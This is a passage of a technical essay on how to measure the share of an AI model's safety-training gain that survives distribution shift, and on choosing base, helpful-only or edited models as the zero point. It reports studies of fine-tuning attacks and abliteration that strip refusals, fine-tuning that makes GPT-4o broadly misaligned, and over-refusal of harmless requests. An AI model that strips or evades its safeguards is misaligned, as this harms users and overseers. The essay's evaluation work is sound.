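If a researcher measures the gain from safety tuning as the difference in score between each tuned model and its own base model, the gain is 42.5 points with standard pretraining and 28.1 with safety pretraining. Safety tuning appears to achieve a third less after safety pretraining, although the resulting model is slightly safer. The gain is smaller because safety pretraining had already made the base model safer, and subtracting the base model's score leaves out that improvement.

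The choice of base model also changes how much of the safety gain seems to last. These figures concern survival through further training, but the same arithmetic applies to distribution shift. Measured from its own base model, the safety-pretrained model keeps (28.8 − 23.0) / (28.8 − 0.7), or 0.21, of its gain after the mathematics fine-tuning. Measured from the standard base model, it keeps (44.1 − 23.0) / (44.1 − 0.7), or 0.49. The first share covers the gain from safety tuning alone, and the second also includes the gain from safety pretraining. The calculation is only illustrative, because Maini and colleagues tested the base models on half-finished harmful texts and the later models on chat requests.

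Li and colleagues use a different method, which they call safety reflection pretraining. They split web documents into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category. They inserted the label right after the segment. They ended the document after an unsafe label, so the model learns to stop once it has written something harmful. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and used the same format in post-training.

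After post-training, the reflection model, a standard model and SafeLM all had attack success rates near zero on direct harmful requests. When an attacker fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, the rates for the standard model and SafeLM rose above 75%, while the reflection model's was 7%. That protection depends on the provider controlling both the fine-tuning and the way the model runs. Without that control, the reflection model's rate rose to 79.5%.

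To find out what pretraining contributed, Li and colleagues trained another model on the reflections only in post-training. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe responses, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on them throughout, although it raised slightly fewer false alarms. It also stopped reflecting much sooner when trained further on harmful answers. Subtracting the score of the reflection model's own base version would remove pretraining's contribution from the result. To include that contribution, a researcher needs a base model with ordinary pretraining, and will usually have to train one, because a developer who adds safety data to pretraining has little reason to produce a second model without it.

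Outsiders may not know whether a model's pretraining data contained refusals, because a developer can call the model "base" either way. They also can't tell from the refusal rate alone where the refusals came from. Qwen3.5-9B's 97.5% refusal rate could come from deliberate safety pretraining, large amounts of synthetic chat data, or both.

### What subtracting a base model measures

Even when pretraining contains no safety data, the gain over a base model combines the effects of instruction tuning and safety training. Learning to answer requests is a large change in itself. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports that base models rarely gave valid responses, but could follow a wide range of instructions after being fine-tuned on answers alone, without the requests.

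The same method worked for refusals. An and colleagues mixed between 100 and 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models declined unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on matched pairs of requests and refusals. The tuning data contained no unsafe requests, so the models must have learned to recognise them in pretraining. An untuned base model behaved similarly when shown a few sample answers in its prompt, one of them a refusal.

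A base model's refusal rate can understate how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, because in some cases it fails to refuse only because it fails to reply sensibly at all, as when LLaMA 1 repeats the instruction. Post-training removes those failures, so measuring the gain from the base model counts that improvement as safety.

The effect on the retained share can be worked out if a checkpoint exists between the two stages. Let I_in and I_out be the refusal rates of the instruction-tuned model before safety training, and let the base model be the reference, R. Each safety gain then splits into two parts:

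T − R = (I − R) + (T − I)

The retained share measured from the base model is a weighted average of the shares for the two stages:

retained share = w · (I_out − R_out) / (I_in − R_in) + (1 − w) · (T_out − I_out) / (T_in − I_in)

The weight w is the fraction of the in-distribution gain that instruction tuning produced, (I_in − R_in) / (T_in − R_in). If instruction tuning produced little of the gain, w is near zero, and using the base model as the reference gives almost the right answer for safety training. If it produced most of the gain, the result mainly describes instruction tuning. This applies to Olmo 3, whose whole improvement over the base model came during instruction tuning.

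Instruction tuning can also reduce refusals, especially if its examples all show an assistant complying. Suppose a base model refuses 40% of requests on both tests, and instruction tuning lowers this to 10%. Safety training then raises the refusal rate to 90% on one test and 60% on the other, as in the running example.

| Reference model | Gain in distribution | Gain under shift | Retained share |
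|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (40, 40) | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Instruction-tuned model (10, 10) | 80 | 50 | 0.63 |

Safety training raised the refusal rate by 80 points in distribution and 50 under shift, so 0.63 is the share that belongs to it. On both tests, the first 30 points only replaced refusals that instruction tuning had removed. The base model hides that work and makes the safety training look less durable than it was. (In this example w is −0.6, which is possible because the two stages pushed in opposite directions.)

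The combined figure is the right one for some purposes. A developer deciding whether to publish a base model as well as its chat version needs to know how much the two differ in safety, and it matters little which training stage made the difference. The combined figure also suits a comparison of two complete post-training recipes on one base model. Each recipe includes its instruction data, so any safety gained from well-chosen ordinary examples should count in its favor.

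A base model is also a suitable reference when safety training starts from it directly. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on refusals with a standard method. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to 17.0%, while refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 0.8% to 18.8%. Here the base model is also the last checkpoint before safety training, so the whole change comes from that training, though part of it may come from learning how to reply.

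The approach requires a base model that can take the tests. In the corresponding Mistral experiment, Yu and colleagues had to start from the instruction-tuned version because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format.

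## How prompts and scoring rules set the reference model's refusal rate

Every base-model refusal rate in the previous section depends on how the researchers prompted the model and which replies they counted as refusals. Changing either one can move the same model's rate by tens of percentage points. The baseline a researcher subtracts therefore reflects the prompt format and scoring rule as well as the model.

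### Prompt format

Chat models have a template, a fixed layout with special markers where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Developers use it throughout post-training, so the finished model handles it reliably. A base model has had no such training, so the researcher has to choose a format for it.

One option is to prompt the base model with the chat version's template. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, this worked for the Qwen 1.5 base model, but the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The researchers had to edit the template slightly for Gemma, adding colons and naming the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model".

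Another option is plain text, with the request after "User:" and the model's reply after "Assistant:". This format produced the 13% refusal rate for Pythia 12B. The contributor who reported that rate then added a system prompt from the chat model Vicuna, a passage before the conversation that describes the assistant as giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". With this prompt, Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", replies to the effect that the model did not understand the request or was not capable of it.

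Suppose Pythia were the reference model in the running example, where T_in is 90. With the plain format, R_in is 13 and the safety gain in distribution is 77 points. With the system prompt, R_in is 100 and the gain is −10 points. If Pythia refused as often on the shifted test as in distribution, the retained share would be (60 − 13) / 77, or 0.61, with the plain format and (60 − 100) / (−10), or 4.00, with the system prompt. The second figure is misleading because the gain in its denominator is negative.

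Researchers can also put worked examples in the prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a widely used prompt with a system message and three fixed examples that gets a base model to answer as an assistant without any training. *Refuse without Refusal* added two examples of safe replies to harmful requests and tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The models complied with 0% to 6% of harmful requests, so safety training could reduce compliance by at most six percentage points from this baseline. But the score reflects what a base model can pick up from the two examples as well as what it does by default.

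Researchers can also test a base model without an assistant in the prompt, as Maini and colleagues did with half-finished harmful texts. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) likewise scores base models on how they continue the beginning of a harmful prompt. This is a reasonable way to study pretraining, but the result isn't a refusal rate, and subtracting it from a chat model's refusal rate would compare scores from different tasks.

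### Three ways to score a reply

The simplest rule checks for stock phrases at the start of the reply. *INSEP* (2026), which studies a defence against attempts to remove a model's refusals, searches the first 150 characters for 23 phrases. The list in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "I don't", so a reply that begins "I don't understand" counts as a refusal.

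A second rule hands the request and the reply to another language model, the judge, and asks whether the reply is a refusal.

The third rule has a judge rate how usable the harmful answer is. StrongREJECT is a common choice, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives its formula:

harm score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if not. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the calculation rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.50) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal gets 0, and so does an attempted answer rated 1 on both scales. To use this as a safety score, a researcher would subtract it from 1.

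The rules differ most on replies that are neither refusals nor useful answers, which weak models produce often.

| Reply to a harmful request | Opening phrases | Judge labels refusals | Judge rates usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Safe |
| The request repeated | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Safe |
| "I don't understand" | Refusal, if the phrase is listed | Depends on the instructions | Safe |

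The middle column assumes that the judge classifies replies by whether they refuse, as in *INSEP*. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instead classifies them by whether they comply, and its instructions give the same label to replies that refuse, redirect or stay "too vague". Nonsense would probably get that label too. The last column is also idealized, because *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judge models overrate the harm in empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it.

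Phrase lists are also unreliable when the two models word their refusals differently. They suit models that refuse in stock phrases. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), for example, 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. But they miss refusals such as "It is highly illegal and dangerous", which one model in *Refuse without Refusal* gave after training on explanations alone. If the trained model uses stock phrases and the reference model doesn't, phrase matching misses more of the reference model's refusals and exaggerates the safety gain.

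### When a failed answer counts as a safe one

A weak reference model might respond to 100 harmful requests with 10 refusals, 40 harmful answers and 50 nonsensical replies, and do the same on the shifted test. Its score then depends on how the researcher treats nonsense, but the trained model's scores of 90 and 60 don't, because the trained model always replies coherently.

| Treatment of nonsense | Reference score on both tests | Gain in distribution | Gain under shift | Retained share |
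|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as not refusing | 10 | 80 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Counts as safe | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Left out of the total | 20 | 70 | 40 | 0.57 |

Counting nonsense as safe is defensible when measuring how much harmful material a model produces. But in a baseline for safety training, it gives the reference model credit for being unable to answer. Post-training makes the model more capable and removes that accidental protection, so safety training has to offset the loss before any gain appears.

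Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, show that a model unable to do a harmful task can score as safe as one that refuses it. They asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and counted a reply as harmful only if it contained a sequence that passed computer checks for biological plausibility and toxicity. Claude Opus 4.6 and Ministral-3-8B both had a harm rate of 0.0%. Claude refused every request, while Ministral refused none but gave a sequence of usable length in only 0.6% of its replies. Of the 27 models that refused at most 90% of requests, nine had harm rates below 5%, which the researchers attribute to limited biological ability.

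The same thing can happen to a model that normally understands requests, if the test makes them hard to read. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models harmful requests in plain English and in an encoded form. Harmful answers fell from 22.9% to 0.1% with the encoding, which would look like almost perfect safety on a two-way score. But Maddula labeled safe replies and failures of comprehension separately. Safe replies also fell, from 76.9% to 32.9%, while failures of comprehension rose from 0.3% to 65.6%. For example, Mistral 7B answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. The 65.6% figure may be somewhat high, because the judge labeled replies as failures of comprehension more readily than a human annotator did.

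Separate labels take little effort to add. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) has its judge mark a reply "Invalid" if it loops, makes no sense or merely repeats the question. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) pairs a safe-or-unsafe judge with a separate gibberish detector. Leaving invalid replies out of the total, however, limits the reference model's score to the requests it gave valid replies to, and those requests may be easier or more familiar than the rest. Reporting invalid replies as a separate category avoids this.

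Claims of inability are harder to classify. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals where the model lacks the means or information from those where it objects for reasons such as law or privacy. Only the second kind is plausibly a result of safety training. But wording doesn't reliably distinguish them, since GPT-4o's standard refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", is phrased as an inability. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a judge to sort refusals into safety refusals, refusals for lack of information and others, and a manual check suggested that most of the "others" were safety refusals.

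### Why harmless requests belong in the test

Testing a model on harmless requests helps show whether a high refusal rate reflects recognition of harm or general unresponsiveness. *Base LLMs refuse too* did this for its base models, but the contributor who reported Pythia's 100% refusal rate gave no rate for harmless requests. If Pythia also refused requests for recipes under that system prompt, the 100% would not be evidence of whether it can recognise harm.

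A model's refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't show how often it also refuses harmless ones. In its worked-example experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* varied only the wording of the two safety examples. When these contained a stock refusal followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set and 48% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. When they contained only the explanation, it refused 94% of the harmful requests and 19% of the harmless ones. The two prompts give almost the same R_in, but the model is much better at telling harmful from harmless requests with the second.

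Ordinary harmless requests are useful too. A model that refuses to discuss how to "kill" a computer process may be reacting to one word, but a model that can't produce a recipe has a more basic problem. Counting only refusals on these requests would miss nonsense answers. Maini and colleagues labeled responses to harmless requests as helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals or full refusals. A reference model that gives many unhelpful answers is failing for reasons that have little to do with safety.

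The scoring rule also has to suit harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) scored versions of Gemma-2-9B on such requests in two ways. With phrase matching, the refusal rate rose from 0.4% in the base model to 36.0% after supervised fine-tuning on data that included safety examples. With LlamaGuard-3, a classifier of harmful content, the rate appeared to fall from 3.2% to 0.0%. The fall is an artefact, because a needless refusal contains nothing harmful and the classifier labels it safe. The paper suggests that the base model's 3.2% consists of refusals without the usual phrases, but it could also consist of harmful answers.

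### How reliable judge models are

Judge models usually recognise refusals better than phrase lists do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The human annotators agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3%, which left little room for improvement. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a Claude judge agreed closely with a human on refusals in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, while a simple phrase detector missed most of the softer refusals.

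The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Refuse without Refusal* gave one judge model two sets of instructions for the same replies to harmless requests. The judge rated 81% of replies as compliant under the looser instructions and 71% under the stricter ones, which did not accept evasive or partial answers. Human annotators rated 74% as compliant. The judge's agreement with the humans (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.48 under the looser instructions and 0.81 under the stricter ones. But stricter instructions are not always better. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a widely used refusal judge wrongly flagged replies that declined and then gave general information on the harmful topic, until the researchers rewrote its instructions.

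Some results barely depend on the judge. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) scored one safety method with four judges and got rates of compliance with harmful requests between 1.96% and 2.82%, even though the other three judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of a sample of individual replies. This is reassuring for a model that almost never complies, but less so for a reference model that gives a mixture of refusals, half-answers and nonsense. For that model, disagreement over 15% of replies could move the score by 15 points if every disagreement went in the same direction.

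Judges also do worse on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better with explicit harms such as violence. If the shifted test covers different subjects from the in-distribution test, some of the apparent shift may come from the judge. Coarser labels improve agreement between judges. The two judges in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) agreed much more often on borderline replies after the researchers merged three labels into "safe" and "unsafe". But merging labels also hides failed answers, so the finer labels are worth the extra disagreement when the reference model is weak.

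### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

If every model gets an identical prompt, a difference in scores can't be attributed to a friendlier wording for one of them. But the same text may be a clear request to one model and noise to another, as the chat template was for Gemma's base model. *Refuse without Refusal* left Qwen2.5-7B out of its worked-example results because the model often produced end-of-text markers under a prompt that worked for Llama and Mistral. Using an identical prompt in that situation would mean comparing one model's refusals with another's malformed output.

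Choosing the best-suited prompt for each model aims to hold constant how well each model recognizes that it has a request to answer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* follows this policy, using official templates for tuned models and templates "for the best output quality" for base models. However, the policy gives the researcher a choice that can decide the result. A researcher could get a large safety gain over Pythia by picking the plain format, or no gain by picking the system prompt. One safeguard is to choose each prompt before looking at any refusals, based only on how often the model answers harmless requests sensibly.

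*Base LLMs refuse too* removed Vicuna's system prompt when it tested LLaMA 1, Vicuna's base model, so that the model couldn't "cheat" by learning from it. That makes sense for finding out what pretraining alone produces. But if Vicuna keeps its system prompt, the difference between the two models includes the effect of the prompt as well as that of training. Testing Vicuna both with and without the prompt would show how large the prompt's effect is.

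For a base model, the prompt that suits it best is usually a better choice than the trained model's prompt, provided the researcher uses it on both the in-distribution and the shifted test. If the format changed between the tests, the gap between R_in and R_out would partly reflect the prompt. If the reference model and the trained model both handle the same template well, there is no reason to use different prompts for them.

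## Helpful-only models as the zero point

A helpful-only model avoids most of the prompting problems of base models. It has been through post-training, so it accepts the same chat template as the safety-trained model and replies sensibly to ordinary requests. Ideally, it differs from the safety-trained model only in lacking safety training. In practice, many helpful-only models still refuse some requests, and developers have trained others to comply so readily that they may refuse less than a model without safety training would.

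### What the subtraction removes

A helpful-only model has already had instruction tuning, so subtracting its score comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training than subtracting a base model's score does.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) contains an early comparison of this kind, between models trained with reinforcement learning on helpfulness data only and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each step. They rated the helpfulness-only models as more helpful and more harmful.

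The harmlessness gap between the safety-trained and helpful-only models was much smaller than in the researchers' earlier work. They suspect this was because new rating instructions asked crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged thoughtfully with a harmful request over replies that evaded it. This change probably lowered the safety-trained models' scores and raised the helpful-only models' scores. The measured gap therefore still depends on the scoring rule, even when the reference model is well matched.

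Helpful-only models are especially useful when the shifted test involves long tasks with tools, which a base model could hardly attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated social media platform on which a model has to run a political influence campaign lasting several weeks. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, while the fully trained version refused to take part. Since the helpful-only version could do the task, the refusal can't be put down to a lack of ability. (The two results still can't be subtracted, because one is a score for carrying out the campaign and the other is a refusal.)

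Developers usually build helpful-only models for purposes other than serving as a zero point. Anthropic uses them to measure what a model could do for a malicious user. *Constitutional AI* used one to write harmful replies, which the model then criticised and revised to produce training data. For both purposes, the fewer refusals the better. A zero point should instead refuse as often as the trained model would have without its safety training, and that rate may be well above zero.

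### Three ways to make one

A developer can leave refusals out of the training data, train a model to comply, or edit a finished model so that it stops refusing.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's original LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, without training it to refuse. They read its replies to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. They then trained other versions from the same base model, adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to the same general data. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the model gave needlessly cautious replies to more than half of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

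These models are small and now old, but the design is well suited to measuring what share of a safety gain is retained. The reference model and the trained models have the same base model, general data and training settings, so a difference in safety almost certainly comes from the added examples.

However, the reference model, which was trained without safety data, was already safe on one kind of request. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful instructions into questions about the model's opinion by putting "Do you think that" in front of them. The model answered these questions safely but still complied with the original instructions.

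Keeping refusals out of the training data is also hard. The 100 safety examples that first made a difference were only 0.5% of the mixture, so a few stray refusals in a general dataset could have a similar effect. Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model trained on Open Assistant, a general collection of conversations. It gave 24 unsafe replies out of 50, and they concluded that the collection must contain some safety data.

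Another possible explanation is Guanaco's system prompt, which asks for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", the same phrase as in the Vicuna prompt that raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%. Whatever the cause, the choice between the two models changes the measured gain. A trained model that replied safely to 90% of these instructions would show a gain of 78 points over the LLaMA version and 38 over Guanaco.

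Some developers filter out refusals and then also reward compliance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query.

Developers rarely publish this much about their helpful-only models, so Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, built one from public data and tested it after each step. They wanted a model that could judge other models' answers under any safety policy without applying its own. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on conversations between people and ChatGPT, then used DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. They filtered both datasets with a classifier to remove examples that taught the model to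 refuse, and added DPO pairs in which the worse reply was a refusal.

The third approach, commonly called abliteration, is to edit the parameters of a safety-trained model so that it refuses far less. Outside researchers can download edited versions of many open-weight models without the developer's help. But the edit may not undo everything the safety training changed.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared models before and after abliteration. Abliteration generally made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the drop was smaller in models whose pretraining combined filtered text, rewritten passages, warning tags and refusals. The abliterated versions of a safety-pretrained model and an ordinarily pretrained one may therefore not have the same zero point.

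A developer's description may not make clear which approach it used. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to helpful-only snapshots from which the company had "removed" safeguards and harmlessness training. In the September card, Anthropic writes in one place that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and in another that it had "reduced harmlessness training". "Removed" could mean that the company left the training out or undid it afterwards, and "reduced" suggests that some of the training remained.

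### Leftover refusals

The version that Ko and colleagues trained on unfiltered data refused 53.01% of the requests in four test sets, and their finished helpful-only model still refused 15.06%. These totals include many harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the harmful ones alone, the helpful-only model's rate depended heavily on the test set:

| Harmful requests from | Trained on unfiltered data | Helpful-only |
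|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.2% | 15.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6% | 16.2% |
| OR-Bench | 76.6% | 13.3% |
| XSTest | 92.0% | 45.5% |

The unfiltered version had no separate safety dataset but learned to refuse from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, even though Ko and colleagues used a release that left out toxic conversations. Their classifier marked 832,858 of about 1.96 million replies (42%) as refusals. It somewhat overcounted them, since in a separate check it marked 13% of compliant replies as refusals. Still, a model trained on this data would be a poor example of a model without safety training.

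Filtering the fine-tuning data was the most effective step, reducing refusals after fine-tuning alone from 70.95% to 28.76% of all requests. Some of the remaining refusals may come from pretraining, because the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 47.5% of harmful requests in the tests by Peng and colleagues. Others may come from refusals that the filter missed. The classifier missed about 4% of refusals in the separate check, and if its miss rate was the same on the ChatGPT conversations, tens of thousands could have stayed in the training data.

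Helpful-only models from large developers also sometimes refuse requests. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused biology tasks, and OpenAI's helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3-mini still refused in some domains, although the company had trained it without safety data. Wang and colleagues add that in those domains it was often easier to persuade to comply than the ordinary version. A refusal rate on plainly worded requests would not capture that difference.

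### Overshoot

A reference model overshoots when it refuses less often than the trained model would have without safety training. Training for compliance can cause this because it removes refusals unrelated to safety, such as "I don't know" responses.

Ko and colleagues tested for this with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The version trained on unfiltered data declined to answer 20.02% of them, and the helpful-only model declined 2.38%. Both were right on fewer than 5% of the questions they attempted, so most of the extra answers were wrong. The classifier had removed admissions of ignorance from the training data along with safety refusals. If a harmful request needs specialist knowledge, a model without safety training might say it doesn't know, whereas this helpful-only model would probably make something up. If the judge counts only refusals, the difference between those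 replies looks like an effect of safety training.

Ko and colleagues also filtered the preference data in a way that favoured compliance. To discourage refusing, they removed pairs in which the better reply was a refusal, including the 4,398 in which only the better reply refused. They kept the 10,383 pairs in which only the worse reply refused, and added more like them. A developer who wanted a zero point would do better to remove every pair in which either reply is a refusal.

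Overshoot can be larger when the safety score measures something other than refusals. Wang and colleagues gave the helpful-only GPT-4o 44 prompts that might bring out malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions, such as a request for quick ways to make money. It scored 7% for misalignment. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model did not behave maliciously in general.

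An answer that encourages suicide goes beyond failing to refuse. Training the model to answer every query may have caused it, or a GPT-4o without safety training might have answered the same way. A version with only the filtering step would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

The helpful-only model's 7% misalignment score also shows that a model can comply with harmful requests and still do well on another safety measure. If the safety score were 100 minus the misalignment score, this model would score 93, and safety training could add at most seven points.

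Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so the earlier safety training had given almost no lasting protection. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice, the helpful-only version became much more misaligned than the safety-trained one, which suggests that some protection had survived. As in Plaut's study, the reference model in each comparison went through the same later training as the safety-trained model.

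### How each error changes the retained share

In the running example, the safety-trained model refuses 90% of harmful requests in distribution and 60% under shift. Suppose that a model with ordinary instruction tuning and no safety training would refuse 20% on both tests. The correct zero point is then 20%. Leftover refusals would put the helpful-only model's refusal rate above 20%, and overshoot would put it below.

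| Helpful-only reference model | R_in | R_out | Gain in distribution | Gain under shift | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct zero | 20 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 0.57 |
| Leftover refusals on both tests | 35 | 35 | 55 | 25 | 0.45 |
| Leftover refusals in distribution only | 35 | 20 | 55 | 40 | 0.73 |
| Overshoot on both tests | 0 | 0 | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Overshoot in distribution only | 0 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 0.44 |

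Leftover refusals always make the measured gain too small on the test where they occur, and overshoot makes it too large. The effect on the retained share depends on how much of the error falls on each test. An equal amount of overshoot on both makes safety training look stronger and more durable than it was. If the compliance training worked only on familiar requests, perhaps because all its examples were English chats, safety training looks stronger but less durable than it was.

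Let S be the correct retained share, and let e_in and e_out be the amounts by which the helpful-only model's scores exceed the correct zero on each test. They are positive for leftover refusals and negative for overshoot. Then:

measured share − S = (S · e_in − e_out) / (T_in − R_in)

With 15 points of leftover refusals on both tests, the error is (0.57 × 15 − 15) / 55, or about −0.12, which lowers the retained share from 0.57 to 0.45. The error is zero when e_out equals S times e_in. For example, if a helpful-only model refused 34% in distribution and 28% under shift, its refusal rates would be 14 and 8 points too high, but the retained share would still be 32/56, or 0.57.

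The test results from Ko and colleagues show how much the choice can matter with real models. Take the version trained on unfiltered data as the trained model, AdvBench as the in-distribution test and the harmful requests in XSTest as the shifted test. (This is only an illustration, since neither set matches the conversations the model learned from.) The trained model refuses 90.2% and 92.0%. Four models from the same study could serve as the zero point:

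| Reference model | AdvBench | XSTest, harmful requests | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals filtered from the fine-tuning data only | 39.6% | 66.5% | 0.50 |
| Refusals filtered from both datasets | 21.7% | 49.5% | 0.62 |
| The same, with added pairs that penalise refusals | 15.2% | 45.5% | 0.62 |
| Unfiltered version, later fine-tuned to stop refusing | 19.8% | 29.0% | 0.90 |

All four are attempts to remove refusals from the same base model, but the retained share ranges from 0.50 to 0.90. Adding the pairs that penalise refusals changed the reference model but not the share, because it lowered the two refusal rates by 6.5 and 4.0 points, a ratio of 0.61, close to the share of 0.62.

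The model behind the figure of 0.90 is the least suitable of the four, because the fine-tuning that stopped it refusing also damaged its general abilities. It scored 23.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 63.2% for the version it came from. The judge also marked it as refusing 25.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 29.0% of the harmful ones, so it seems to have lost most of its ability to treat them differently. Some of its apparent refusals may be poor answers. The finished helpful-only model kept its general abilities and scored 66.3% on GSM8K.

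None of this establishes which share is correct, because nobody has measured the correct zero point. Testing a helpful-only model on general tasks and harmless requests can at least show whether it is badly damaged.

### One safety method, two starting points

The curriculum study by Kumar and colleagues provides a rare comparison between edited models and ordinary releases. It trains models in stages on safety examples ordered from easy to hard. The main experiments start from edited versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, so the models have to learn safety from the new training. The researchers then repeated the experiments on the ordinary releases of the same three models with identical settings.

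The table gives the rate of harmful responses (lower is safer), averaged from the individual results for three models on three shifted tests, AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI.

| | Starting from edited models | Starting from ordinary releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new safety training | 84.9% | not reported |
| After standard DPO | 23.5% | 2.1% |
| After the staged method | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| Advantage of the staged method | 13.6 points | 0.7 points |
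| Reduction relative to standard DPO | 58% | 35% |

The staged method's advantage is about 19 times as large in the main experiments as with the ordinary releases, mostly because the ordinary releases left little room for improvement. With them, standard DPO left an average of only 2.1% harmful responses, so even a perfect method could not have beaten it by more than 2.1 points. In five of the nine combinations of model and test, the rate after standard DPO was already 0.3% or lower. Almost all the remaining harmful responses were on SORRY-Bench, where the staged method lowered the average rate from 5.7% to 4.0%.

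As a proportion of the harmful responses that standard DPO left, the two results are much closer, at 58% and 35%. The second figure is less certain because Kumar and colleagues ran each combination in the repeat only once, whereas they ran the main experiments three times with different random seeds. The staged method did better in seven of the nine combinations and tied in the other two, where standard DPO had already reached zero. That suggests a real effect, though its size could easily change in another run.

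The judge model's errors make rates near zero harder to interpret. In a check of 200 responses from the main experiments, it disagreed with human annotators on 14, and in 13 of those it had labeled a harmful response safe. It may therefore have missed a few harmful responses behind some of the zero rates in the repeat.

The in-distribution results support the headroom explanation. The in-distribution test measures how often a model favours the safe answer of a pair. Standard DPO scored between 84% and 90% on it, so both sets of models had room to improve. The staged method beat standard DPO by an average of 1.8 points when training started from the edited models and 1.6 points when it started from the ordinary releases, so its advantage barely depended on the starting model.

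These figures cannot be used to calculate what share of the safety gain survives the shift for either starting point, because the in-distribution and shifted tests use different measures. The study also does not report the models' in-distribution scores before training or, for the ordinary releases, their scores on the shifted tests before training.

The starting model in this study is a possible zero point, but it also affects the trained model, since each method begins from it, so the two sets of runs should not be mixed. Models trained from ordinary releases with standard DPO give harmful responses 2.1% of the time on average, and the edited models give them 84.9% of the time. The difference is 82.8 points, but most of it would come from the original developers' training, because their releases already had very low rates of harmful responses. The edited model is a reasonable reference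 for measuring all of a model's safety training, but the reference for DPO applied to an ordinary release should be that release.

The edited models are also imperfect zero points. Before the new training, Yi-1.5-9B gave harmful responses to only about 74% of requests, compared with 90% or more for LLaMA-3-8B. The other 26% could be leftover refusals or answers too poor to do harm, and the score does not distinguish them. Editing may also hide refusals without removing everything the model learned about when to refuse. If so, the new training might partly restore old behaviour and produce a larger gain than the same examples would in a model that had never learned to refuse. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, but one could run the same training on an instruction-tuned model made without safety data.

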